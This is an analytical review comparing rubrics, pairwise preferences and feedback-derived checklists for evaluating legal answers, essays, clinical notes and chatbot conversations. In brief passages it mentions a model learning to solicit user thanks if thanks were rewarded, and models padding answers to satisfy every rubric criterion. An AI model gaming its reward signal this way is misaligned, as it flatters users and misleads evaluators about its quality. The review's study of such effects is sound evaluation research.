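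*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways around this. One is to measure how well people agree with each other when they use each method. This needs no outside standard, but people can agree for bad reasons. For example, people using a rubric that scored only word count would agree almost perfectly.

Researchers can also look for an outside indicator of quality, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a student's marks in another exam. Good indicators are rare in fields like law. Researchers could ask lawyers which of two briefs won its case, but a strong brief can still lose, and a weak one win, depending on how well the facts and the law support its side.

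The remaining option is to produce responses that differ in quality by design, then check which method recovers the intended order. This avoids using either method to define quality, but it works only if the researchers changed quality itself and not just something correlated with it.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues used this last approach. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of realistic legal work compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks include drafting questions for prospective jurors and revising a clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. The rubrics give points for substance, structure and style, and deduct points for faults such as invented material.

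Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Its instructions set the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for each task, so the results do not depend on a few unusually good or bad texts.

The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

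| Result | Direct preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where "good" ranked above "intermediate" | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "good" | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
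| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubric, a "single judgment" in the first row is a comparison of one lawyer's scores for two answers, with ties counted as half right. Guessing would give 50% in that row and an average correlation of zero in the next. Direct preferences were clearly better on both measures and took less than half the time. Yang and colleagues also tried language models as judges, and all eight recovered the order better by choosing directly than by scoring.

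### Why one gap is so much larger than the other

The gap for single judgments is modest, at about 13 percentage points, but the gap in correlation is almost as large as the difference between a random order and a perfect one. This is mainly because the correlations are calculated after pooling.

Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 preferences. If each lawyer independently favours the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will favour it only about 64% of the time, so pooling widens a 13-point gap to 29 points. The correlation also moves in large steps because there are only three levels to rank, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

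The real preferences did about as well as this calculation suggests, and the rubric scores did slightly worse. Yang and colleagues point out that average rubric scores converge on the order the rubric implies. If a task's rubric tends to give the intermediate answer more points than the good one, adding more lawyers won't correct the order. Preferences have the same weakness if the lawyers share a bias.

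The pooled figure matters to a developer ranking systems with many annotators. For someone relying on one lawyer's opinion of a single pair, the relevant figure is 66.9%, so even the better method contradicted the intended order about a third of the time.

The lawyers did not agree much with one another either. Two lawyers judging the same levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. If each had independently favoured the higher level at the average rate of 66.9%, they would have agreed 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). So there is little sign of agreement beyond a general leaning towards the higher level. But the two lawyers usually read different versions of the answers, which would reduce agreement.

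### Length, and criteria that did not separate the answers

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers were plainly not choosing by length alone, or they would have scored far above 66.9%. But length could still have helped them, so Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again in a follow-up. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by about as many words as it had been shorter.

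The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate the role of length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an answer by *L* points, that being shorter hurts it equally, and that everything else contributes *Q* points:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length is associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length.

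Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them. If none of it were legitimate, the excellent answers would win about 57% of the time at equal length, which is close to the rubric's 54.2%. That comparison would slightly favor the rubric, though, because length may also have helped the rubric scores. The follow-up did not repeat the rubric scoring.

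A different problem with the rubrics was that they gave both answers the same number of points in about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Even when an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer got more points in only 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Removing the deductions for faults hardly changed the ranking.

The content of the criteria probably explains most of the ties. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined, 67 of 84 items matched one of the six qualities the model had been told to vary, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. If a criterion is that the answer identifies a contract clause, an answer that only mentions the clause gets the same point as one that explains how it could hurt the client. The rubrics may be good for checking that an answer contains what a client needs but poor at separating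 three answers by the same capable model.

This is a reason to be careful about applying the result to rubrics derived from rationales. A rationale usually names a difference between two responses, so the resulting criteria should at least separate the pairs they came from, while criteria that experts write in advance might not separate any pairs. But if these lawyers had explained their choices, many might have praised thoroughness, and a rubric condensed from their explanations could have reproduced their preference for length.

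There is also some doubt about the intended order of the levels. An attorney with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method for producing them and found the differences realistic. In the other check, GPT-5.4 chose between answers in pairs and preferred the higher level 69 times out of 100 for excellent against good and 67 times for good against intermediate. This second check is itself a direct preference, so it could confirm only differences that direct preferences detect.

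The most experienced lawyers also agreed with the order least often. Those with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of their preferences, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. If the order reflected legal quality, senior lawyers should recognise it at least as well as less experienced ones. The difference may be due to chance, since the senior group had only seven lawyers, but it would also be expected if experience made lawyers less impressed by long answers.

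### Comparing responses is separate from using criteria

JudgmentBench had the lawyers with rubrics both use criteria and score one answer at a time. The advantage of the preferences could therefore have come from comparing answers, from judging each answer as a whole, or from both. These differences can be separated, since a person could compare two answers on each criterion or give a single answer one overall mark.

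*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of comparing items instead of rating them, because its annotators used the same criteria for both tasks. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared paintings in pairs on the same five dimensions.

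The five experts agreed more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Zhao and colleagues also converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs with comparisons and 28.7% with ratings.

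One reason is that people use the same rating scale differently. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Direct comparison removes that source of disagreement. Its advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, so comparing seems to help most where a criterion is vague. For chatbot responses, that would suggest having annotators compare responses on tone but check each one separately for a missing fact.

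Practice could also explain part of the improvement, since the experts always compared the paintings after rating them. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, and the ratings took 7. A single comparison took roughly as long as a rating, but the experts judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of the 50 paintings. JudgmentBench had only three answers per task, which form three pairs, so each lawyer made the same number of judgments with either method. The time that comparing saved in JudgmentBench would not carry over to a large set of responses if annotators had to judge a large share of the possible pairs.

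The extra time that comparisons take might be better spent on collecting ratings from more people. Ratings from three experts correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, while comparisons from one expert correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. On average, three experts needed about 1.4 hours for their ratings, and one needed about 7.2 hours for the comparisons. These correlations slightly favour the group of three, because three people make up more of the full panel.

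*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that people were faster and more consistent when they compared image captions than when they rated them, but the study had only eight participants.

HelpSteer2 allows a similar comparison for chatbot responses, because its annotators gave both ratings and preferences. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference, so the two methods usually agreed. Some agreement was inevitable, because the same annotators stated their preferences just after rating the responses.

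When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences capture finer differences than a five-point scale can. This is surely true of some pairs, but some of the 45.5% is probably chance, because annotators could not choose a tie and the team's filter kept only the most similar labels.

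Helpfulness ratings and preference labels were almost equally useful for training reward models. On RewardBench, a model trained on the ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7.

### What examiners' time buys

Schools and examination boards have more experience with this choice than AI developers do. They usually measure the reliability of comparative judgment by estimating how much of the variation in final scores reflects real differences between pieces of work rather than error. A reliability of 0.8 means that about a fifth of the variation is error.

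Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They advise researchers to require a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Reaching 0.7 typically takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and reaching 0.9 takes 26 to 37.

Rubrics can also make marking more consistent. *A review of rubric use in higher education* reports that they can lead to "a relatively common interpretation of student performance", though it calls for more rigorous research. High reliability shows only that markers would probably produce similar scores again, so studies with an outside indicator are more informative.

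Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, correlated comparison-based scores and rubric scores with scores on a multiple-choice writing test. The correlation was slightly higher for the comparison-based scores. A comparison took 94 seconds on average, and a rubric score took 119. But for reliability to exceed 0.8, each essay had to appear in about nine comparisons. Since each comparison covers two essays, that is 4.5 comparisons per essay, or about seven minutes, versus two minutes for one rubric score.

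A fair test must allow both methods the same amount of time. Walland and Benton (2026) came close to this in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, which used essays from GCSE English exams, taken by students in England at about 16. Normally one examiner marks each essay against a detailed scheme, choosing a level for each of two criteria and then an exact mark within that level. They tried a simpler version in which examiners chose only a level, from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. They also had examiners compare essays in pairs and sort them in packs of ten. As an outside indicator, they used each student's mark for a similar essay in another exam.

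| Method | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marking, one examiner | 22 | 0.50 to 0.73 (from earlier research) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only, one examiner | 8 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only, three examiners | 23 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Packs of ten, each essay in three packs | 23 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pairs, six comparisons per essay | 27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
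| Pairs, ten comparisons per essay | 46 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs, about 19 comparisons per essay | 85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Comparisons eventually gave the highest correlation, but took almost four times as long as three examiners using the simple criteria. For any fixed amount of time, the simple criteria did best. Choosing an exact mark within each level seems to have added very little. On the same essays, the detailed scheme predicted the other essay with a correlation of 0.63, while a single examiner choosing only levels reached 0.62 in about a third of the time.

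These results are the best evidence here for scoring parts of a response separately. They also suggest that some of the success of comparative judgment comes from having many judges, a possibility Walland and Benton mention. A developer who uses a rubric could get the same benefit by keeping it short and asking several people to apply it.

The differences between the methods are less certain than they look in the table. Each new method had its own set of 150 essays, and the essays in the packs had a lower correlation to begin with. The differences in correlation among the three new methods were not statistically significant, and the methods' reliabilities are on different scales. Examiners had marked the other essay by criteria, which could have favoured the simple criteria. But when Walland, Benton and a colleague had that essay scored by comparisons instead, the comparisons did not predict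 its scores any better.

JudgmentBench and the exam study reach nearly opposite conclusions about rubrics. The exam criteria are broad and have several levels, so an examiner can give more credit to the better organised of two essays that cover the same points. Many items in the legal rubrics are closer to a checklist. The essays also came from students of varying ability, while one model wrote all the legal answers, and responses are easier to score one at a time when they are very different.

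### Qualities missing from the list

Sadler would expect even the better rubrics to miss important features of some essays. Published lists of essay criteria usually have 6 to 12 entries, but he had earlier collected more than 50 criteria from such lists and could have added others. Any usable rubric therefore includes only some of the possible criteria.

He proposes that a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create either an outstanding piece of work that does not excel on every criterion or one that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality. Few lists for judging chatbot responses would pass this strict test. A reply to someone whose father has just died could be accurate, well organised and polite, and still be bad.

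Sadler says that experienced markers notice such discrepancies and often resolve them by changing the scores for individual criteria until the total matches their overall impression. Some also choose a total first and then divide the points among the criteria. A completed rubric can then look like a set of separate judgments when it actually records a direct preference. The JudgmentBench lawyers presumably did little of this, since their rubric scores followed the intended order less well than the preferences did.

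This habit would be especially misleading for diagnosis. Sadler observes that markers often agree on the overall grade but disagree substantially about the separate criteria, so a developer could have a reliable total score and still be wrong about which fault to fix.

Sadler based these observations on conversations with university teachers and does not say how often each problem occurs. He assumes that a careful overall judgment can capture what the criteria miss, but the length experiment shows that overall judgments also have faults. He excludes work whose quality the criteria fully define, such as a technical design that only has to function, run efficiently and survive difficult tests. Many programming tasks for chatbots probably belong in that category.

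Sadler's strongest objection is to criteria fixed in advance. A teacher who has given students a list of criteria cannot fairly use another that turns out to matter, but a developer has made no such promise and can add it. Condensation would help here because annotators see the responses before they write their reasons, much as Sadler's holistic markers form an overall judgment first and work out the criteria afterwards. It does not solve the sampling problem, since a short list still leaves out most of the pool of possible criteria.

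### The closest attempts with learned rubrics

Some evidence suggests that the reasons of many judges can together form a sensible rubric. In *Comparative Judgment*, people who compared essays by second-language writers gave widely varying reasons, but collectively those reasons came close to an established scoring rubric. But the raters made direct comparisons, so the study does not show whether a rubric built from their reasons would have improved anyone's judgment.

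*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to rank three answers to a research question and then rank three rubrics for the same question. The experts considered how much important content each rubric covered and how usable it would have been for the ranking they had just done. Human-written rubrics won only 28% of the time, and rubrics that a language model wrote in the usual way won 40%. A third kind, produced by the study's own method, did significantly better than both. But the experts never used the rubrics to score an answer. The legal rubrics in JudgmentBench had also passed expert review.

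Lv and colleagues tested rubrics written by a model trained on experts' choices between research reports. Rubric scores identified the preferred report in 65.7% of new comparisons. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. If that is right, the rubrics were already close to the best possible result.

That limit is probably too low. If the correct answer in the test was the majority choice of three experts, as it was in training, the rubrics should be compared with how often one expert sides with the majority. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and on the rest two of the three were in the majority:

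0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3 ≈ 0.86

This 86% is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote helps decide the majority. Even so, the rubrics may be much further from human performance than the six-point gap suggests. No human scored the reports with the rubrics, so the errors could come from the rubrics or from the automated scoring.

JudgmentBench could support a more direct test, because Yang and colleagues have released the answers and invite other researchers to try different rubrics on them. But the lawyers' comments would provide little material for a rubric. Commenting was optional, and the instructions asked lawyers to comment only on what their choice or score did not capture.

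## Reports from products and working teams

A product in daily use can collect the comments that JudgmentBench lacks. Most are about a single response rather than a comparison, and they come from users who were pleased or annoyed enough to write. The most detailed account of condensing such comments comes from Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients.

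### From clinicians' comments to a checklist

In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) started with about 22,000 patient visits for which a clinician had left a comment and a rating of one to five stars. One of the paper's invented examples is the comment "Prefer past tense" with a four-star rating. The team worked on the assessment and plan, the part of the clinical note that contains the diagnosis and the planned tests and treatments. About 7,700 comments concerned this part.

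GPT-4o read these comments in eight batches and wrote 97 yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" always meant a better note. The team then linked any two questions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, and GPT-4o merged each linked group into one question. If question A is linked to B and B to C, all three merge, even if A and C are quite different. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this step rigorously and may have lost some nuanced questions.

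Another model removed questions that did not apply to every visit or that required other parts of the note, which left 50. One rejected question asked whether the plan covered all of the patient's chronic conditions. Some patients have none, and the checklist has no "not applicable" answer. Requiring every question to apply to every visit keeps scoring simple, but it would remove a question about drug allergies.

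The team then tested whether a language model judge could apply each question. For each one, a model rewrote ten passing notes so that they would fail, and the judge was supposed to answer "no" to the rewritten notes. The team dropped ten questions on which the judge answered "no" less than 70% of the time, including one about speculative language.

A judge could pass this test by detecting that the rewritten note was worse in general, while largely ignoring the question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping health conversations and responses fixed. Every verdict should have reversed, but the judge changed only 16.8% of its verdicts on one model's responses and 32.2% on another's. Abridge's judge may be better, but testing it would require changing the questions as well as the notes.

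Finally, an algorithm searched for the set of questions with the highest score:

score = 0.5 × coverage + 0.5 × diversity − 0.0005 × number of questions

Coverage is the share of comments that at least one question addresses. Diversity is higher when different questions address different comments. If diversity stays the same, an extra question has to address about eight more of the 7,700 comments, raising coverage by 0.001, to be worth adding. A dangerous fault that only five clinicians reported might therefore not get a question.

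The best set had 25 questions, some of which still overlap. Two are about the names and doses of medications, so a note can lose two points for one error there. Two others mention the history of present illness, a different part of the note.

### The comparison with a checklist written without feedback

For comparison, GPT-4o wrote ten questions without seeing any comments.

| Measure | Without feedback (10 questions) | From feedback (25 questions) |
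|---|---|---|
| Coverage of comments | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Diversity | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Accuracy in predicting one or five stars | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average loss of score on damaged notes | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| Higher scores for preferred notes in 109 pairs | not significant | significant |

The two checklists had almost the same coverage. If the figures refer to all 7,700 comments, the 15 extra questions covered only about 77 more of them. Even on the formula that the team used to select the questions, the feedback checklist scored only slightly higher than the other, at 0.9400 against 0.9325. GPT-4o could apparently write questions covering most of clinicians' complaints without seeing any of their feedback.

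The measure is also lenient, because a model checks only whether a question addresses the subject of a comment. A question about whether the plan is detailed could count as addressing almost any complaint about a missing fact. AutoLibra's coverage is stricter, since it requires a matching verdict on the same piece of work.

The rating test is weaker evidence for the feedback than it seems, because it does not show that a note's score on the checklist predicts its rating. The classifier received only a list of the questions that matched the clinician's comment, not the note itself, and predicted whether the rating was one star or five. There were 1,113 one-star comments and 680 five-star comments, so always guessing one star would be right 62% of the time, the same accuracy the classifier reached with the short checklist. It did better with the longer checklist because satisfied and dissatisfied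 clinicians wrote about somewhat different subjects.

The team damaged 207 public reference notes by deleting, repeating and shuffling sentences, among other changes. Each question scores 0 or 1, so 2.30 can't be the average loss per question. If it is the number of answers that changed from "yes" to "no", notes lost 2.30 points out of 25 on one checklist and 0.91 out of 10 on the other. Both losses would then be about 9%, and the advantage would disappear. If the figures are percentage points, the advantage is real but both losses are small. The feedback checklist apparently also lowered the scores of notes that a model had only paraphrased.

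The results for particular kinds of damage are more informative. The short checklist's scores did not change significantly when sentences were repeated or shuffled, because all ten of its questions concern the note's content. The feedback checklist has several questions about organisation and redundancy. These questions are the best sign that the comments contributed something, although GPT-4o might also have covered organisation if the team had asked it for 25 questions.

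In the 109 pairs, at least two of the company's clinical experts had agreed on the better note. The preferred notes scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist but not on the short one. This doesn't establish that one checklist is better than the other, because the two results could still be close. A longer checklist also has a statistical advantage. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how length affects a test's reliability, is

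new reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where *r* is the old reliability and *n* is how many times longer the test becomes. If ten questions have a reliability of 0.5, adding 15 more of the same quality raises it to 0.71. The longer list could then detect smaller differences between notes even if the comments had added nothing.

The report shows that a company can turn thousands of comments into a usable checklist, but not how much the comments helped, because the checklists also differed in length and in how the team selected the questions. In a proper control, GPT-4o would write 97 questions without the comments, and the team would apply the same filters until 25 remained. Zhou and colleagues also propose checking whether doctors agree more when they evaluate notes with the checklist than without it.

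### When users leave only a thumbs up or down

Most users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot who rated a conversation gave no reason for the rating. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to supply the reasons. In their method, SPUR, GPT-4 reads a conversation with its rating and lists up to three patterns that could explain the rating. It then condenses these patterns into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction, and revises both lists after each batch.

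To score a new conversation, GPT-4 rates the influence of each sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction it finds from 1 to 10, then subtracts the dissatisfaction total from the satisfaction total. With rubrics from about 400 conversations, it classified 77.2% of the remaining conversations correctly, compared with 73.7% without a rubric.

Many of the signs describe the user's behaviour, such as expressing gratitude or asking a follow-up question. These signs help estimate satisfaction, but "the user says thank you" gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Rewarding it in training would also be risky, because a model could learn to solicit thanks.

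The rubrics did not transfer well between products. On three datasets of task-oriented conversations, rubrics derived from the dataset being tested had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, an average of 13% higher than Bing Copilot's rubric. For a booking chatbot, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were new, including failed bookings and false confirmations.

Lin and colleagues also trained two small classifiers to detect gratitude and complaints in users' messages, and ran them in production for a week. Users expressed satisfaction more through thumbs ratings and dissatisfaction more in their messages. A team that studies only conversations with thumbs ratings would therefore miss many complaints.

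### A rubric for a debugging assistant

In *RUBICON*, Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) extended SPUR to assistants for specialised work, using 100 conversations with an assistant that helps programmers find errors in C# code. The paper doesn't name the programming tool, but Microsoft's blog post on *RUBICON* gives Visual Studio as its example. Two of the researchers labeled the conversations as good or bad according to whether the assistant had given concrete help. They labeled 20 together and another 20 independently, agreeing on 17, and then divided the remaining 60 between them.

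RUBICON adds a description of the assistant's task and general principles of good conversation to GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 then writes a large pool of criteria, and an algorithm picks the ones that best separate good conversations from bad. The researchers used half of the conversations to build the rubric and half to test it. The third column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

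| Rubric | Accuracy | Bad conversations recognised, out of 25 | Share classified at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot's rubric | 70% | 13 | 58% |
| Bing Copilot's rubric, edited by an engineer | 76% | 16 | 64% |
| SPUR, using the debugging conversations | 58% | 10 | 28% |
| RUBICON | 76% | 14 | 84% |

The engineer replaced seven of Bing Copilot's 20 criteria by intuition, and the result was as accurate as RUBICON. But RUBICON could classify 42 of the 50 test conversations with high confidence, compared with 32 for the engineer's version (last column). That would be useful to a team that wants to automate the clear cases and read the rest. However, the cut-offs for high confidence seem to depend on the test labels, so they might work less well on new conversations.

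Without the description of the debugging task, RUBICON's accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. The rated conversations could not replace the developers' knowledge of what the assistant was for.

The extracted reasons were useful even before GPT-4 condensed them. One was that the assistant could not open a file the user had linked. From this, the developers realised that users had no good way to supply new files and sometimes confused the assistant with others in the same program. They would not have learned either from a "helpfulness" score. Biyani and colleagues say that the company now uses RUBICON to monitor two assistants and call the results promising, but it is hard to judge whether they are without a comparison.

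Later researchers have treated SPUR mainly as a method to improve on. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral category and, because SPUR had only two categories, counted SPUR scores near zero as neutral. Most of SPUR's results on three datasets were below 50%. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) still includes a SPUR-style rubric as a baseline.

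Other teams have involved experts more directly. For *ConDABench* (2025), a test of data analysis assistants, experts explained what they had looked at when labeling conversations good or bad. One resulting question credits an assistant for eventually providing a solution, even an incorrect one. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), language models found patterns in real conversations with coding agents, and experts merged and split these patterns until the list settled at 24. Two of the patterns distinguish external failures, such as network problems, from failures caused by the agent's earlier actions, so that a developer does not blame the agent for an outage.

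### Why models lost to professionals

OpenAI used experts' written reasons to diagnose how models performed, but did not turn them into a rubric. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or a spreadsheet. Professionals compared the results with a human expert's work without knowing which was which, and justified their choices in detail. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

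The team grouped the justifications to find out why models lost. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The team gave each loss only one label, or none if the reason was unclear, so a document that was badly formatted and also ignored an instruction would count under only one of those faults. Fixing a model's most common fault can therefore make another fault look more common, even if the model makes that second fault no more often than before.

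Based on this diagnosis, the team instructed GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them for errors. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate, which was based on experts' preferences rather than the categories, rose by five percentage points. However, anyone who opened the PDFs could have noticed the black squares, so the gain does not show that grouping the justifications was necessary.

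The reasons also give little indication of how severe the failures were. Other experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29% of its work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings, they judged GPT-5's work to be better. Some of the reasons analyzed were therefore for choices that another expert would have reversed.

### Criteria that change during grading

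All these methods treat the collected reasons as a fixed record of what people want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw participants' criteria change as the participants worked. Nine professionals who built software with language models tried a tool called EvalGen, and most used it to evaluate a model that listed up to three well-known people or organisations mentioned in a tweet.

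EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several automatic tests for each. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that agree best with those marks. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of errors, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

Two participants wanted every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most were. One of them also marked some outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A rubric based on those grades would include a standard the grader no longer held.

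Grading specific outputs also revealed that participants could agree on a criterion's wording but interpret it differently. Participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that "#Nike" should not produce an entry at all, while another would accept "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which searched for the "#" character and satisfied only the second person.

The study doesn't show that the later criteria were better. The participants may have learned what they cared about, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. Either could explain the change from "all" to "most" proper nouns. The sessions were also short, with at most 40 minutes for the tool, and did not include a working product.

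Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). The team developed criteria with teaching experts and kept revising them. The experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some struggled to write criteria because they knew little about AI. A company that plans to update its rubric regularly will need to keep its sessions with experts short.

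A rubric fixed early will miss faults that its authors have not yet seen. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

One EvalGen participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Someone who looks at 20 outputs has a 64% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 5% of outputs, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1%. They would need to look at about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. Outputs from the current model, however many they look at, won't include faults that only its successor will have.

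### Updating a rubric as models change

A rubric can also become too easy. Chen and colleagues point out that models eventually learn to satisfy all the existing criteria, so the scores no longer distinguish good responses from better ones. Several recent methods therefore add criteria automatically.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses during training and adds criteria as weaknesses appear. One added criterion was that a response should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which would penalize a model for listing everything to satisfy a rubric. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, instructs a model to add up to five criteria that distinguish the current responses from each other, or none if the existing rubric is sufficient.

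*Rubricon* (2026), unrelated to Microsoft's RUBICON, generates responses intended to satisfy the current rubric, looks for remaining defects and turns them into criteria. This resembles Sadler's search for work that meets every criterion but is still not good. *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent but looks for differences among a model's attempts instead of asking a user for grades.

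These methods can find differences much faster than people. But an EvalGen user also decides whether a difference matters, and a model that takes over this decision may add criteria nobody wants. The new criteria also have to work together. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that scoring requires rules that cover every input and knowledge of which criteria separate one score from the next. A sensible compromise would be to let a model propose criteria and ask users to approve them after seeing examples.

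Developers should be more cautious about removing criteria, because one that no longer distinguishes between the current model's responses could still reveal a fault in the next version. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a stable core of criteria, such as factual accuracy and safety, and changing only the detailed items.

Changing a rubric also makes scores from different months hard to compare. Suppose an old model meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria and scores 0.80. The developer then adds two harder criteria, and a new model meets nine of the 12 and scores 0.75. If the old model meets neither of the new criteria, it would score only 0.67 on the new rubric, so the new model is better despite its lower score. Developers can avoid this mistake by saving the old model's responses and scoring them again with the new rubric.

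The LLM judge can change even if the rubric stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by switching to a smaller judge, or by telling the same judge to choose the lower score whenever it hesitates between two. To detect such changes, a developer can keep a fixed set of responses and score them regularly. Shan and Shao propose a measure for each criterion:

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original scores

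Measuring drift by correlation catches a judge that starts to rank responses differently, but not one that becomes uniformly stricter. If every score falls by one point, the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is zero. The developer should also check whether the average score has changed.

People's standards need the same kind of check. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart, with one idea repeated in both. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so much of the change in individual ratings could be random inconsistency.

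The importance that researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed about the same. If annotators of AI responses are similar, a developer could keep the weights for some time but would need to check more often how people apply each criterion. But the researchers rated every idea on the same eight dimensions in both rounds, so the study could not detect new criteria like those EvalGen's users wanted to add. To find such criteria, a developer would need to ask users, each time the product changes, what the current list leaves out.
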